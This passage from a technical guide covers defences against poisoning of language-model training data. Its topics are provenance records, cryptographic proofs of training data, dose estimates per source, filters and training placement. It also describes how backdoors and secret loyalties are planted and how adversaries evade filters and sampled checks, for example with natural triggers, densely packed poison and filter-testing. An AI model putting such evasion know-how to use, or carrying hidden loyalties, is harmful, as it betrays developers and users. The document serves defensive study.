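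An attacker who expects rewriting could choose a trigger that reads like normal text, which might also make the attack stronger. In Boisvert and colleagues' experiments with directly planted web traces, a natural-looking trigger worked 98.2% of the time at a dose of 5%, compared with 8.4% for a random string of the same length. Neither team tested how often natural triggers survive rewriting.

An endorsement must be a check that items can fail, so rewriting alone doesn't count as one, because it rejects nothing. Rewriting can still justify more trust on one point, that the text no longer contains artificial strings. For that, the rewriting model must itself deserve the higher grade and must not obey instructions hidden in the page. The developer should also plant test strings and measure how well rewriting removes them. A biased model can add poison to clean text. Draganov and colleagues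 made their Reagan backdoor partly by using a model with a hidden preference for Reagan to paraphrase harmless prompts.

Rewriting a text does not count as endorsement of its claims, recommendations or associations. In the router example, rewriting would fix the forum's spelling but keep the advice to switch off the firewall. The advice might look more reliable because the clumsy wording and unknown account name would be gone. To raise the grade of those answers, someone would have to compare each recommended setting with the manufacturer's manual and reject the answers that fail. That check could raise an answer only as far as the downloaded model's middle grade, because a hidden preference in the model may leave no detectable sign in the answer. To get a higher grade, the engineer would have to use a more trusted model.

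## Provenance records and what they prove

When a model rewrites a forum thread, the new text has no account names, no web address and often little of the original wording. A developer can then connect the text to the thread only through a record stored with it. Without that record, the developer cannot give the text the forum's trust level, and will struggle to trace it if it turns out to be poisoned.

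### What a useful record contains

The table shows a full record for one of the router answers in the earlier example. A model wrote that answer from a thread where a stranger advised readers to switch off the firewall. The details are invented.

| Field | Example | What it helps the developer do |
|---|---|---|
| Source address and capture time | The thread's web address; 3 March 2026, 09:12 | Grade the source; find other text from the same site |
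| Author or account | "netfix77" for the firewall post | Grade each post separately; find the account's other posts |
| Content hash | One for the saved page and one for each later version | Notice changes |
| Licence | The forum's terms of use | Show a right to use the text; it adds little to security |
| Generating model | Exact version and instructions | Find other text by the same model |
| Transformations | Extraction tool, filter scores, rewriting step | Find the step that added or missed the poison |
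| Approvals | Who admitted the forum as a source, and any exception to the rules | Hold someone to account |
| Training runs | Which runs used the answer, when and how often | Find the affected models |

Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording several of these fields, including stable addresses with timestamps for web text and a log of every transformation. They consider recording the generating model critical because of subliminal learning, which works best between models with the same base. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds approvals, exceptions for particular sources, and the dataset versions behind each released model.

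*Audit Trails* sets a minimum of one record for each component of a corpus. That is too coarse for tracing poisoned data, because all of Common Crawl would count as one component. A record for each item would take little space. At one kilobyte each, records for a billion documents fill one terabyte, while 10 trillion tokens of text fill about 40 terabytes. Storing the model's full state at every training step is much harder, and Banerjee and Aarne expect it to create major storage bottlenecks.

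### Where a web page loses its origin

Text extraction usually removes the link to the author, and later rewriting usually removes the link to the page. This judgement is based on how public tools work, because commercial developers don't describe their record-keeping in detail.

When a crawler saves the router thread, it can fill in the first three fields. Common Crawl stores an address, a capture time and a hash with each saved page, and the page's code still shows which account wrote which post. After extraction, a user name may survive as a stray word, but nothing marks where that user's words begin and end. FineWeb, an open corpus built from Common Crawl, publishes each document with its address, crawl date and archive file, but has no field for an author. A better extraction tool could save the account name and position of each post before it removes the markup.

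Filters mostly discard whole documents and leave the rest unchanged, so the records of the remaining documents survive if the software copies them along with the text. Removing duplicates can do more harm. If ten sites carry the firewall post, the developer may keep one copy and delete the other nine and their addresses. The remaining address may belong to a site that copied the post, and a later search for text from the original forum would then miss the post.

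When a model rewrites a text, the text's hash changes, and a search for the old wording may find nothing. Each rewritten item therefore needs the identifiers of all the model's input texts. Provenance can also be lost just before training, when the software commonly joins documents into sequences of equal length and shuffles them. A log of these sequences alone is of little use without an index linking them to the documents.

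### What hashes, signatures and logs prove

A matching hash proves that a file has not changed since someone hashed it, not that its content was harmless. A Merkle tree extends this to a whole dataset. The developer hashes every document, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, called the root. For four documents with hashes h₁ to h₄, where H is the hash function and ∘ joins two values:

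root = H(H(h₁ ∘ h₂) ∘ H(h₃ ∘ h₄))

Changing any document changes the root. A developer can publish the root without revealing the data, and later prove to an auditor that a particular document was in the dataset. The proof consists of the hashes the auditor needs to recompute the path from that document to the root. For a billion documents, that is about 30 hashes, or one kilobyte. The proof covers only the dataset under that root, and the developer might have trained the model on other data.

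A digital signature proves that the holder of a particular secret key signed a file. If a data vendor signs each delivery, it cannot easily deny later that it delivered those files. But a signature doesn't show who did the work. Former Mercor employees alleged that a project manager's father did the work. If so, a signature would not have revealed it, because the vendor would have signed his answers like any others. Anyone who steals the key can also produce valid signatures.

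In an append-only log, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so altering an old entry changes every later hash. Someone who controls the whole log could still rewrite it from the beginning. Giving outsiders the latest hash at regular intervals makes this detectable, because a rewritten log would not match their copies. A match proves that the log's history has not changed since the outsiders received the hash, but not that the entries were true when written or that nothing was left out.

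These methods reveal a change but cannot undo it. Banerjee and Aarne therefore also recommend keeping copies in separate places, checking the hashes regularly, and using write-once storage, which prevents overwriting but also preserves any files that were already poisoned when they were stored.

### Bills of materials and content credentials

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a product. Software companies use these lists to find out, for example, which of their programs contain a faulty library. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now also have fields for models and datasets. An unsigned list proves only that somebody made certain claims. A tool called AIBoMGen produces a signed list during training, with hashes of the datasets (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*). The hashes tie the claims to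 particular files but don't show who wrote the text in them.

C2PA content credentials do a similar job for single files, mostly images, video and audio. C2PA is an industry coalition that publishes a standard for attaching to a file a signed statement of how it was made and edited. A valid credential proves that the signer made the statement about that file and that the file has not changed since. But an attacker can also attach a valid credential to a poisoned image. Most web content has no credential, so a missing one is no sign of an attack. A developer who accepted only files with credentials would lose nearly all web content.

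### Proving which data trained a model

A perfect record of a dataset proves little about what a model was trained on if an insider can slip extra files into the training run. Proof-of-training-data protocols address this problem. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines one as a procedure by which a developer convinces an outside verifier that particular data produced a particular model.

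In their version, the developer gives the verifier the data, the training code and snapshots of the model saved during training. The dataset itself determines the random seed, the number from which the software derives the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. For documents d₁ to dₐ, a hash function H and a random number s_rand that the developer picks:

seed = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand)

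Changing a single character in one document produces a completely different training order. To lie about the data afterwards, a developer would need a false dataset whose order happens to match the snapshots. The verifier can test the match because a model temporarily memorizes recent training data, so each snapshot should predict the latest documents unusually well. Running these tests on 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. The verifier repeats any part of the training that looks suspicious, which takes additional compute.

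The memory test cannot find data that the developer never declared, because the verifier doesn't know what to test for. Large additions still show up as unusually big changes between snapshots. Choi and colleagues demonstrated this on a model with 124 million parameters by adding roughly 25 million tokens of foreign data, or 5%, to one stretch of training. That is nearly 60 times as much text as the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet spot inserted backdoors. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance.

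Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, also try to detect small additions of undeclared data. Their software writes a signed, append-only record of every training step, with hashes of the data and a compact fingerprint of the model's parameters before and after. It then repeats a random sample of the steps to check that the declared data produces the recorded change. In tests on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, checking 1% of the steps almost always detected undeclared data in amounts known to be enough for poisoning. Training the largest model took at most 19% more time and 11% more memory.

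These tests spread the undeclared data evenly over the run. If the software checks each step with probability p, and the attacker tampers with k steps, the chance of catching at least one is:

P(caught) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 1%, an attacker who spreads 250 documents across 250 steps has a 92% chance of being caught. Packing them into ten steps lowers that chance to about 10%. Souly and colleagues found that densely packed poison has less effect per document, but a developer worried about insiders should probably still check more than 1% of steps.

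The fast version also depends on a scrambled program that runs on the trainer's own computers. Liu and Sharma assume that a dishonest trainer cannot copy, alter or imitate the program. That is a big assumption, since cryptographers have broken earlier schemes of this kind.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which need no such program, let a developer prove a statement about data without showing the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that every training step ran correctly on data the developer had fixed in advance from proofs of a single property, such as the model's score on inputs that an auditor chooses, which take less computation. In ZkAudit, a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the developer first proves that a hidden dataset produced the model. Auditors can then query the dataset, for example to count the documents that contain a certain phrase.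 Full proofs are still far too slow for large models. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second to prove each training step of a model with 10 million parameters, and large models have thousands of times more.

Another way to protect secrets is to run the checks on a computer cluster that cannot communicate with the outside world, as *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes. The verifier receives only hashes beforehand, and the data never leaves the cluster.

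All these protocols guard against a dishonest trainer, or an insider who acts like one, but not against a stranger's forum post that the developer collected and declared in good faith.

### How complete records are in practice

Public datasets lack much of the full record. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI and legal experts, traced 1,858 fine-tuning datasets back to their origins for its first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023). More than 70% had no stated licence on GitHub and Hugging Face. The annotators cut that share to 30% by searching papers and project pages, so more than half of the missing licences existed but were not listed with the data. The licences that Hugging Face did show were often in a different category from the one the dataset's author had chosen. The audit gives the share as 66% of the licences analysed in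 its introduction, but as more than 50% in its abstract.

Even this careful audit records much less than a security team needs. It lists the institutions that created each dataset but not the people or accounts that wrote the items, and it uses the publication date instead of the collection date.

A second audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), covered nearly 4,000 datasets. Among synthetic text datasets, the most common entry for the generating model was ChatGPT with no version given, at 15.0%. ChatGPT has run on many models, so a developer can't tell from this entry whether the generator shares a base with the model they plan to train.

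Records for finished models are even less complete. Only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face declare their training data in a machine-readable form, according to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026). In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) looked at models that at least one user had "liked", together with the models they were built on, and could link about 26% to a known dataset. Nearly one in five of the dataset names listed for these models did not lead to a dataset. Where a dataset came with a complete licence notice, only 27.59% of the models trained on it kept the notice. Licence notices do little for security, but these results show how much information can be lost in a single step from dataset to model.

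Disclosure has also become rarer among the models that people use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of Hugging Face downloads going to models that disclosed available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

Automatic tools can only reorganise what developers have written down. Erfan and colleagues generated bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models. Every bill had all the required fields, but these cover little more than the model's identity and the structure of the file. Fields specific to AI were often poorly filled in or empty. *OpenDataArena* (2025), which traces how post-training datasets derive from one another, found the necessary information scattered across papers, repositories and blogs.

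All of these studies examined public material, and most looked mainly at licences. OpenAI or Anthropic may keep far better records internally, but a developer who downloads a public dataset starts with whatever its publisher recorded.

### What governments ask for

Official demands for better records have different purposes.

| Demand | Status | What it asks for | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Data Security*, joint guidance from the US agencies CISA, NSA and FBI with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK (May 2025) | Voluntary | Hashes, signatures on changes to data, and a signed, append-only record of where data came from | Security |
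| Training-content summary under the EU's AI Act | Mandatory | A public summary of training sources | Disclosure |
| California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026 | Mandatory | A public, high-level summary of datasets, including their sources or owners and any use of synthetic data | Disclosure |

A developer could satisfy both laws without being able to trace a single document. Of the three, only the voluntary guidance recommends records that an insider could not alter without being detected.

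### With and without full tracking

In his Forethought research note on data poisoning, Tom Davidson compares two levels of protection against the most serious attacks, in which a model secretly serves an attacker. Under Plan A, a company prevents anyone from swapping the deployed model for another, audits the finished model for hidden behaviour, and tracks all training data in a tamper-proof way. Plan B includes the first two measures but not the tracking.

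Davidson expects Plan B to be insufficient in the long run. Without tracking, an attacker can add poisoned data that bypasses the filters and that auditors never see. The auditors must then find the hidden behaviour from the model alone, even though it may appear only after a password the attacker chose. He thinks today's audits could probably catch a secret loyalty, but that this may change as models get better at hiding things. He would accept Plan B at most as a temporary measure while a company builds the tracking.

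He nevertheless gives Plan B a larger share of research effort, about 55%, compared with 40% for Plan A. If superhuman AI arrives within a few years, companies are more likely to have only Plan B in place. In the longer term, he thinks Plan A is more likely than not, because capable AI systems could speed up the engineering work. He suspects that leading companies today do not meet even Plan B, because they lack reliable protection against a swapped model.

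Davidson's view of Plan B is a forecast, and he proposes experiments to test it. His argument is convincing on one point, since an auditor with the data can do everything an auditor without it can, and more. How much more is less certain, because in the Phantom Transfer experiments even a judge told about the attack missed nearly all the poisoned answers. Tracking would also have to cover the code for the graders used in reinforcement learning.

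### What records allow after discovery

Records are most useful once someone has noticed that a model misbehaves. Suppose users report, a year after release, that a model keeps telling people to switch off their router's firewall. The developer first has to find at least one of the training items responsible. Banerjee and Aarne describe this search as an open problem, but an easier one than general filtering, because the developer knows what behaviour to look for. A text search would probably find the firewall advice, though it would find nothing if the model had picked up a preference from lists of numbers.

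With a provenance record, a developer can start from one item and find related ones, such as other posts by the same account, copies of the post on other sites, and answers that the same model wrote using the same forum. Without a record, the developer can only search for similar wording, which may miss items that have been rewritten.

The developer can then use the list of training runs to identify the affected models. It also has to check whether any of them generated training data for a newer model. OpenAI's public summary lists output from three earlier GPT models among the sources for GPT-6 Astra, so a fault in any of those models would be a reason to check Astra too.

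How much a developer must retrain depends on when the first poisoned item entered training. If it entered only in post-training, the developer can start again from the pretrained model. If it entered 60% of the way through pretraining, a developer with a snapshot from just before that point must repeat the remaining 40% and all of post-training. A developer who doesn't know when the item entered has to start from the beginning.

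The search may miss some siblings. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor but 100 were too few, so removing 200 of the 250 would probably have been enough to prevent it. Other behaviours may need fewer documents, so the developer should test the retrained model for the fault instead of assuming it has gone.

*DebugLM* (2026) proposes a way to avoid some of this retraining. The developer trains the model to link its answers to the datasets behind them. In a debugging mode, the model names the likely dataset with each answer, and the developer can counteract what the model learned from that dataset without retraining. The developer must train the model this way before the fault appears, and the method identifies a dataset, not a single document. The model may also name the wrong dataset, so the developer should check the name against the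 stored records.

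## Estimating poisoning risk source by source

Provenance records help a developer trace poisoned data after someone notices a fault. The developer also has to decide, before training, which sources to check most carefully. Grades alone aren't enough for that decision, because they don't show how many poisoned items a source would contribute.

### From attempts to dose

The HALFLIFE formula of Graf and colleagues gives the probability that one planted comment enters the training set. Two more quantities turn it into a dose: the number of attempts, and the share of poisoned items that the developer's poison detection misses. The extension is this reference's own, and nobody has tested it as a whole:

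expected dose = attempts × P(include) × share missed

The developer compares the result with the dose needed to produce a given behaviour at the training stage that uses the source. P(include) already covers the ordinary quality filters, so the last term should cover only checks meant to find poison. Otherwise the estimate would count the quality filters twice.

The expected dose is an average, and a real campaign may deliver more or less. If every item passed or failed independently, a campaign with an expected dose of 200 would reach 250 less than one time in a thousand, while one with an expected dose of 300 would almost always reach it. Real items are rarely independent, because a filter that misses one comment will probably miss others written to the same pattern. A campaign with an expected dose of 200 could therefore deliver far more or far less.

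Only some of the terms have measured values. Experiments have measured the inclusion probability for comments and the doses for a few simple behaviours. Developers publish no inclusion rates for ratings or vendor data, and the known detection rates come from particular laboratory attacks. The number of attempts is mostly a guess.

The best evidence on poisoning attempts comes from Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. They searched Common Crawl for Poison Fountain's faulty text and code, and for pages from "tarpits", which trap crawlers in endless generated pages. They found 564 distinct documents from three addresses disclosed on Reddit, and one tarpit page had also reached the open corpus FineWeb. These are minimum figures, because they could search only for addresses that someone had made public. However, the document count overstates the amount of poison, since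 reviewers found errors in only 68% of the 322 Poison Fountain documents they read.

The same work found that the public filters used for StarCoder2, a model that writes code, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The 93.6% applies only if somebody uploads the code to a repository, since StarCoder2's training data came from repositories, not web pages. For planted comments, the filters that Graf and colleagues tested kept only 5.5% of pages, so that figure cannot be used to estimate the risk from code repositories.

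### Three sources worked through

Suppose a developer wants to compare web comments, users' ratings and the vendor's batch from the earlier example, which contains 5,000 answers by 50 annotators. The inputs marked "invented" only illustrate the method.

| | Web comments | User ratings | Vendor's example answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack in one training cycle | 50% (invented) | 10% (invented) | 5% (invented) |
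| Attempts if it happens | 10,000 comments (invented) | 10,000 ratings (invented) | 100 answers (invented) |
| Inclusion probability | 4% (measured for one open corpus) | 1% (invented) | 90% (invented) |
| Share missed by detection | 50% (invented) | 50% (invented) | 80% (invented) |
| Dose if the attack happens | 200 | 50 | 72 |
| Dose that worked in experiments | 250 full-length documents, or about 8,400 comments if the amount of text matters | 100 to 200 | 50 to 100 |
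| Average dose over all cycles | 100 | 5 | 3.6 |

The vendor's 5% is roughly the chance of at least one hostile annotator among 50 if one annotator in a thousand is hostile.

Comments deliver the largest dose, but it is between 2% and 80% of what the adversary needs, depending on whether documents or tokens are the right unit. Ratings deliver between a quarter and a half of the dose needed. Only the vendor's 72 answers fall within the range that worked in experiments, even though the vendor has the highest grade of the three sources.

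This ranking is fragile because the adversary chooses the number of attempts. Twice as many comments would deliver a dose of 400. The developer can avoid guessing the number by rearranging the formula:

attempts needed = dose needed / (P(include) × share missed)

Graf and colleagues use the same calculation without the detection term. With the values in the table, an adversary would need at least 12,500 comments, or about 420,000 if the amount of text matters. Poisoning the ratings would take 20,000 to 40,000 of them, which means 2,000 to 4,000 accounts if the developer counts only ten ratings per account. Poisoning the vendor's data would take about 70 to 140 answers, which one or two annotators could write. A developer's security staff can judge whether they would notice 2,000 coordinated accounts far more reliably than they can predict how many ratings a stranger will submit.

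### Why the vendor's average misleads

In this example, 95 out of 100 vendor batches contain no poisoned answers, and the other five contain about 72 each. The average is 3.6 per batch, which is far below any dose that worked in the experiments. The vendor is the safest of the three sources by that measure, but no batch actually contains the average dose.

Two very different attacks can also have the same average. Suppose there is a further 0.1% chance that someone with a stolen password alters all 5,000 answers. With the same inclusion and detection rates, 3,600 poisoned answers would enter training if this happened, so the average is again 3.6. A limit of 20 answers per annotator would greatly reduce the number of poisoned answers from a hostile annotator, but it wouldn't reduce the number altered by someone with the stolen password.

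The developer should therefore report the chance of compromise and the resulting dose separately, with one entry for each kind of event. The vendor's entries would be a 5% chance of about 72 poisoned answers and a 0.1% chance of about 3,600. For the trained model, what matters is the chance that the dose is large enough:

P(enough poison) = P(compromise) × P(dose ≥ dose needed, given compromise)

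If a dose of 72 is enough half the time, the hostile annotator contributes 2.5%. A dose of 3,600 would almost certainly be enough, so the stolen password contributes about 0.1%. Keeping the two factors separate also makes it easier to see that identity checks reduce the chance of compromise, while limits on each annotator reduce the dose.

### Provenance as a prior

A source's grade also affects what a developer should conclude from a suspicious item. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an item is poisoned once a check has found a certain feature in it:

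P(poisoned | feature) = P(feature | poisoned) × P(poisoned) / P(feature)

P(poisoned) is the prior, which is the probability before anyone inspects the item. The developer can base it on the item's provenance.

Suppose the feature is a rare string of symbols that appears in half of poisoned items and in 0.1% of clean ones. These numbers and the priors below are invented.

| | Anonymous comment | Signed item from staff |
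|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of poison | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Probability after finding the string | 4.8%, or about 1 in 21 | 0.05%, or about 1 in 2,000 |

The developer could reasonably discard every comment containing the string, because that loses only about 20 harmless comments for each poisoned one. Discarding 2,000 staff items to remove one poisoned item would be wasteful, and the developer can easily ask the author what the string is for.

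The calculation assumes that the string is equally common in clean items from both sources, but staff who write polished answers may have little reason to use random symbols. If the string appears in only one clean staff item in 100,000, the probability of poison rises to 4.8%, the same as for the comment. The developer should therefore measure how often a feature appears in each source's clean data.

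A mistaken high grade can hide an attack. The prior of one in a million might come from multiplying a one-in-10,000 chance that an adversary can write to the staff's files by the 1% of files that such an adversary is assumed to poison. Suppose an adversary with a stolen signing key has poisoned 100 of 10,000 items, and all the signatures are valid. About 83% of the items with the string are poisoned, but a developer who still relies on the grade will calculate a 0.05% probability of poisoning for each of them and keep them all.

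Counting suspicious items across the whole source would reveal the problem. About 60 of the 10,000 items would contain the string, compared with about ten in a clean set. That is strong evidence against the source, so the developer should lower its grade before judging any single item. A harmless new project that uses unusual symbols could also raise the count, so someone should investigate the cause before deleting everything.

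Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested a similar use of provenance in an AI agent's memory. Each item's trust was the lower of two scores, one for its channel and one for how confident its wording was. The wording score alone was easy to exploit, since false statements in an authoritative tone scored 0.96 out of 1. Even 50 false items from a low-scoring channel could not overturn a belief based on four trusted ones. But the attack succeeded every time when the same falsehoods arrived through a trusted tool and received that tool's score.

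Low scores also hurt the agent's accuracy, which fell from 100% to 54% on average when true corrections came through a low-trust channel. These were small synthetic tests with channel scores fixed in advance, and an agent's memory works differently from training. They still show that grading a source too high can let an attack through and grading it too low can discard useful information.

Most items from a low-trust source are harmless. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), another paper on agent memory, describes a test set in which 18.7% of items were harmless but untrusted and 1.18% were poisoned. Rejecting every untrusted item in that set would discard about 16 harmless items for each poisoned one.

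### How much an accurate filter helps

An adversary can make up for an accurate filter by submitting more documents, as Banerjee and Aarne illustrate with a 99.9% filter. If misses are independent, the number of documents to submit is the dose needed divided by (1 − share caught). The table applies this formula to a dose of 250 documents.

| Share caught | Documents to submit | Tokens, at 1,150 per document | Tokens, at 1,680 per document |
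|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | About 287,000 | 420,000 |
| 99% | 25,000 | About 29 million | 42 million |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | About 287 million | 420 million |

Banerjee and Aarne assume 1,150 tokens per document, but Souly and colleagues, whose result they use, report an average of 1,680. The higher figure increases the amount of text by almost half, to 420 million tokens, but this does not change the conclusion because it is still only 0.00042% of the 100 trillion tokens in Banerjee and Aarne's example.

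The sums are correct, but independence is a strong assumption. Suppose a filter always catches 999 of 1,000 equally common kinds of poison and always misses the other one. It also catches 99.9% on average, but an adversary who happens to use the kind it misses needs only 250 documents. An adversary who uses any other kind will get nothing through, however much they submit.

An adversary who can test documents against the filter, as an insider might, can submit only the ones it misses. Even if misses were independent, testing 250,000 documents at ten a second would take only about seven hours and yield about 250 that pass. In the formula for expected dose, the share missed would then be 100% instead of 0.1%.

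Evidence from quality filters suggests that testing helps an adversary most when they control the whole document. Graf and colleagues planted comments, and rewriting them repeatedly did not significantly help. But a tarpit's operator controls the entire page, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that a trivial formatting change raised the pass rate of tarpit pages from 16.4% to 91.9%. At those rates, an operator would need about 270 attempts to get 250 pages through, instead of about 1,500.

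Published detection rates seldom account for an adversary who adapts. *Utility Under Attack* names this omission as its most serious limitation. A large test set does not solve the problem. In *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) tested a detector of poisoned images on 176,200 images but only three kinds of attack, so their results are weak evidence of how it would handle other kinds.

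Banerjee and Aarne's calculations also assume no false alarms, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. At 1,000 tokens per document, a corpus of 100 trillion tokens contains 100 billion documents. A false-alarm rate of 1% would discard about one billion clean ones. The filter would also catch 249,750 of the 250,000 poisoned documents, so about one in 4,000 discarded documents would be poisoned. Recovering the clean ones by reading every discarded document, at a minute each, would take roughly 8,000 years of full-time work.

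Some filters have much higher false-alarm rates. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports that a filter for image-caption pairs removed 5% to 10% of clean datasets when it processed them separately, but 20% of a clean mixture of the same datasets. Training corpora are mixtures, so testing a filter on one source at a time may understate its false-alarm rate.

For text, *Utility Under Attack* compares detectors on harmless passages that contain words typical of attacks. One filter flagged 1.5% of them, while detectors based on the language model DeBERTa flagged 42.8%. The test was deliberately difficult, so ordinary web text would probably cause fewer false alarms.

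Language models could reread the flagged documents more cheaply than people, but they are not yet a reliable substitute for human reviewers when the errors are subtle. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues gave six models the same instructions they gave human reviewers for finding defects in Poison Fountain's output. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the human reviewers scored 0.92 with each other, while the models scored 0.16 to 0.57 with the humans.

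Banerjee and Aarne conclude that even fairly good filters would reduce a model's capabilities, but that depends on what the filters remove. Ordinary quality filters already discard far more than 1% of web pages, so losing another 1% at random would hardly matter, but it would matter if that 1% included most of the available writing on computer security or most of the text in a small language.

### Checking the estimate

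A developer can replace some guesses with measurements by planting harmless test items. An item might be a paragraph about an invented village, posted as a comment on the developer's own website. If 40 of 1,000 such items reach the final dataset, the inclusion probability is between about 3% and 5.4%, with 95% confidence. The developer can use its own test accounts to take similar measurements for ratings, and can test vendor data by arranging for a few marked answers to enter a batch.

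These measurements are limited because a crawler may treat the developer's website differently from the sites an adversary would choose. Harmless items also can't measure the share of poison that detection misses, because they contain nothing to detect. To measure that share, the developer needs known bad examples and an isolated copy of its data-processing system.

Red-team exercises, in which experts play the adversary, can test how the terms change when an opponent adapts. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise them, and cite Eligible Receiver, a 1997 military exercise in which a National Security Agency team used only publicly available tools to show that existing defences were inadequate. For AI, they propose separate teams for breaking into a developer's systems and for poisoning models, since few people are expert in both. The poisoning teams would work on copies of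 the training system, because an attack on a real run could ruin it.

Banerjee and Aarne would begin by giving the red team full access and knowledge of the defences, then take these advantages away in later rounds. Forethought's proposed experiments run in the opposite order. Starting with full access quickly reveals the worst case, while starting with little access better tests what an ordinary outsider could do. Either way, the exercise estimates what happens if somebody attacks, but not how likely an attack is.

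Banerjee and Aarne are unsure how to run such an exercise for pretraining, because the attack can't be judged until after post-training, which the poison must also survive. A full test would require training a model all the way through. For the largest models, the dose needed in pretraining will therefore still have to be extrapolated from much smaller models.

Real incidents should change the estimate as well. Suppose the developer gives its figure of one hostile annotator in 1,000 as much weight as an actual check of 1,000 people. It then investigates 500 annotators and finds two who tampered with answers. The revised rate is:

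(1 + 2) / (1,000 + 500) = 0.2%

The chance that a batch from 50 annotators includes a hostile one rises from about 5% to about 10%. If a complaint prompted the investigation, those 500 people may not be typical, and the developer should give the result less weight.

A record without incidents should change the estimate much less. Suppose one batch in 20 is compromised but the developer discovers only one compromise in ten. It would still have a 90% chance of discovering nothing in 20 batches. Because each developer sees few incidents, Banerjee and Aarne propose a centre where companies and government agencies would share reports of them. They warn that existing exemptions from US antitrust law may not cover sharing information about data poisoning, so the government would have to provide explicit protection.

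## Using source grades during training

A developer can still use a source they distrust by taking fewer items from it, confining it to an early stage of training, or marking its text with its origin. They can also train separate models on separate parts of the data and combine their outputs by vote.

### Caps and lower weights

A cap limits how many items one domain, account or vendor can contribute. With a cap of 20 documents per domain, a dose of 250 documents requires at least 13 domains. That would hinder somebody who runs a single website full of generated pages, but not an adversary who posts comments on 6,300 pages, probably across thousands of sites. The cap has to be a fixed number, not a percentage. It also needs exceptions, since a cap of 20 would remove nearly all of Wikipedia, but an exception for Wikipedia also helps anyone who plants text there.

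Another option is to down-weight a source by keeping only a random share w of its documents. This multiplies the expected dose of poison by w, so the adversary needs 1/w times as many attempts. At w = 0.1, getting 250 comments into training takes about 63,000 pages instead of 6,300. A filter that catches 90% of the poison gives similar protection, but down-weighting also discards 90% of the harmless text.

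Graf and colleagues propose down-weighting pages that let anyone post without an account. By their own counts, this would affect only about 0.8% of the crawl. An adversary could avoid the down-weighting by registering accounts on other sites.

Graf and colleagues also propose handling comments separately during text extraction, which could mean removing them or filtering them by quality or age. This looks like the better measure because it acts on visitors' text and leaves the article alone, though a forum page consists entirely of visitors' text. Third, they propose comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and flagging new text from users. A new comment under a ten-year-old article may deserve suspicion, but an active forum gains posts every day, and a newly discovered page has no earlier copy. They tested none of these measures.

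Weighting whole sources has some experimental support. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2019) describes a procedure that learns from all available sources while automatically suppressing corrupted ones. In tests, the procedure outperformed several other methods. It addresses sources that differ as a whole, such as laboratories that measure genetic data with different devices. An adversary who poisons 250 pages hardly changes a crawl of a billion pages, so a method of this kind might well give the crawl full weight.

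### Keeping low-trust data out of the last stages

A developer can use low-trust text early in pretraining and reserve the end of pretraining, and all of post-training, for more trusted sources. One reason is that fine-tuning attacks have worked with 50 to 100 examples, fewer than the 250 documents needed in pretraining. Another is that later training can weaken what a model learned earlier. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, which come closest to a direct test of placement, training on clean data after poisoned data almost completely removed a backdoor. Meta was similarly cautious with users' clicks, which it used to help rank answers but not as a direct training target.

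Placement works best against behaviour that ordinary data can correct, such as the company preference that Graf and colleagues planted. It is probably less effective against backdoors, since the backdoors in Hu and colleagues' agents survived several stages of clean post-training.

The rule also has to apply to inherited grades, so post-training should exclude answers that a model wrote from forum threads. Once web text is excluded from the last stages, most of the remaining risk comes from vendors and staff.

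### Labelling text with its source

During training, a source label identifies where a document came from. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) uses these labels to speed up learning, not for security. It puts the web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90% of pretraining. The last 10% uses documents without labels, because models that have only seen labelled text perform worse when the labels are missing.

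Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested them on artificial languages with known rules. Models trained with labels did better when the prompt was long enough to reveal what kind of text it was. When the prompt was short, they were worse at inferring the kind of text, presumably because they had relied on the label during training.

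For security, the important question is whether a model learns to believe some labels more than others. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this with a dataset about 4,000 famous people:

1. They replaced people's names with random aliases and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on questions and answers about them.
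2. The same training data contained definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra", each marked with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other never did.
3. They then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, with both tags but no questions.
4. Finally, they asked about the new aliases.

The model answered better when the definition had carried the reliable tag. Nothing in the second round of training rewarded this, so the first round had changed how the model learned. The difference was small but persisted over 20 runs. It grew with model size and shrank when the model processed more examples per update, so it is hard to predict for a frontier model. The researchers also acknowledge that they used only toy datasets.

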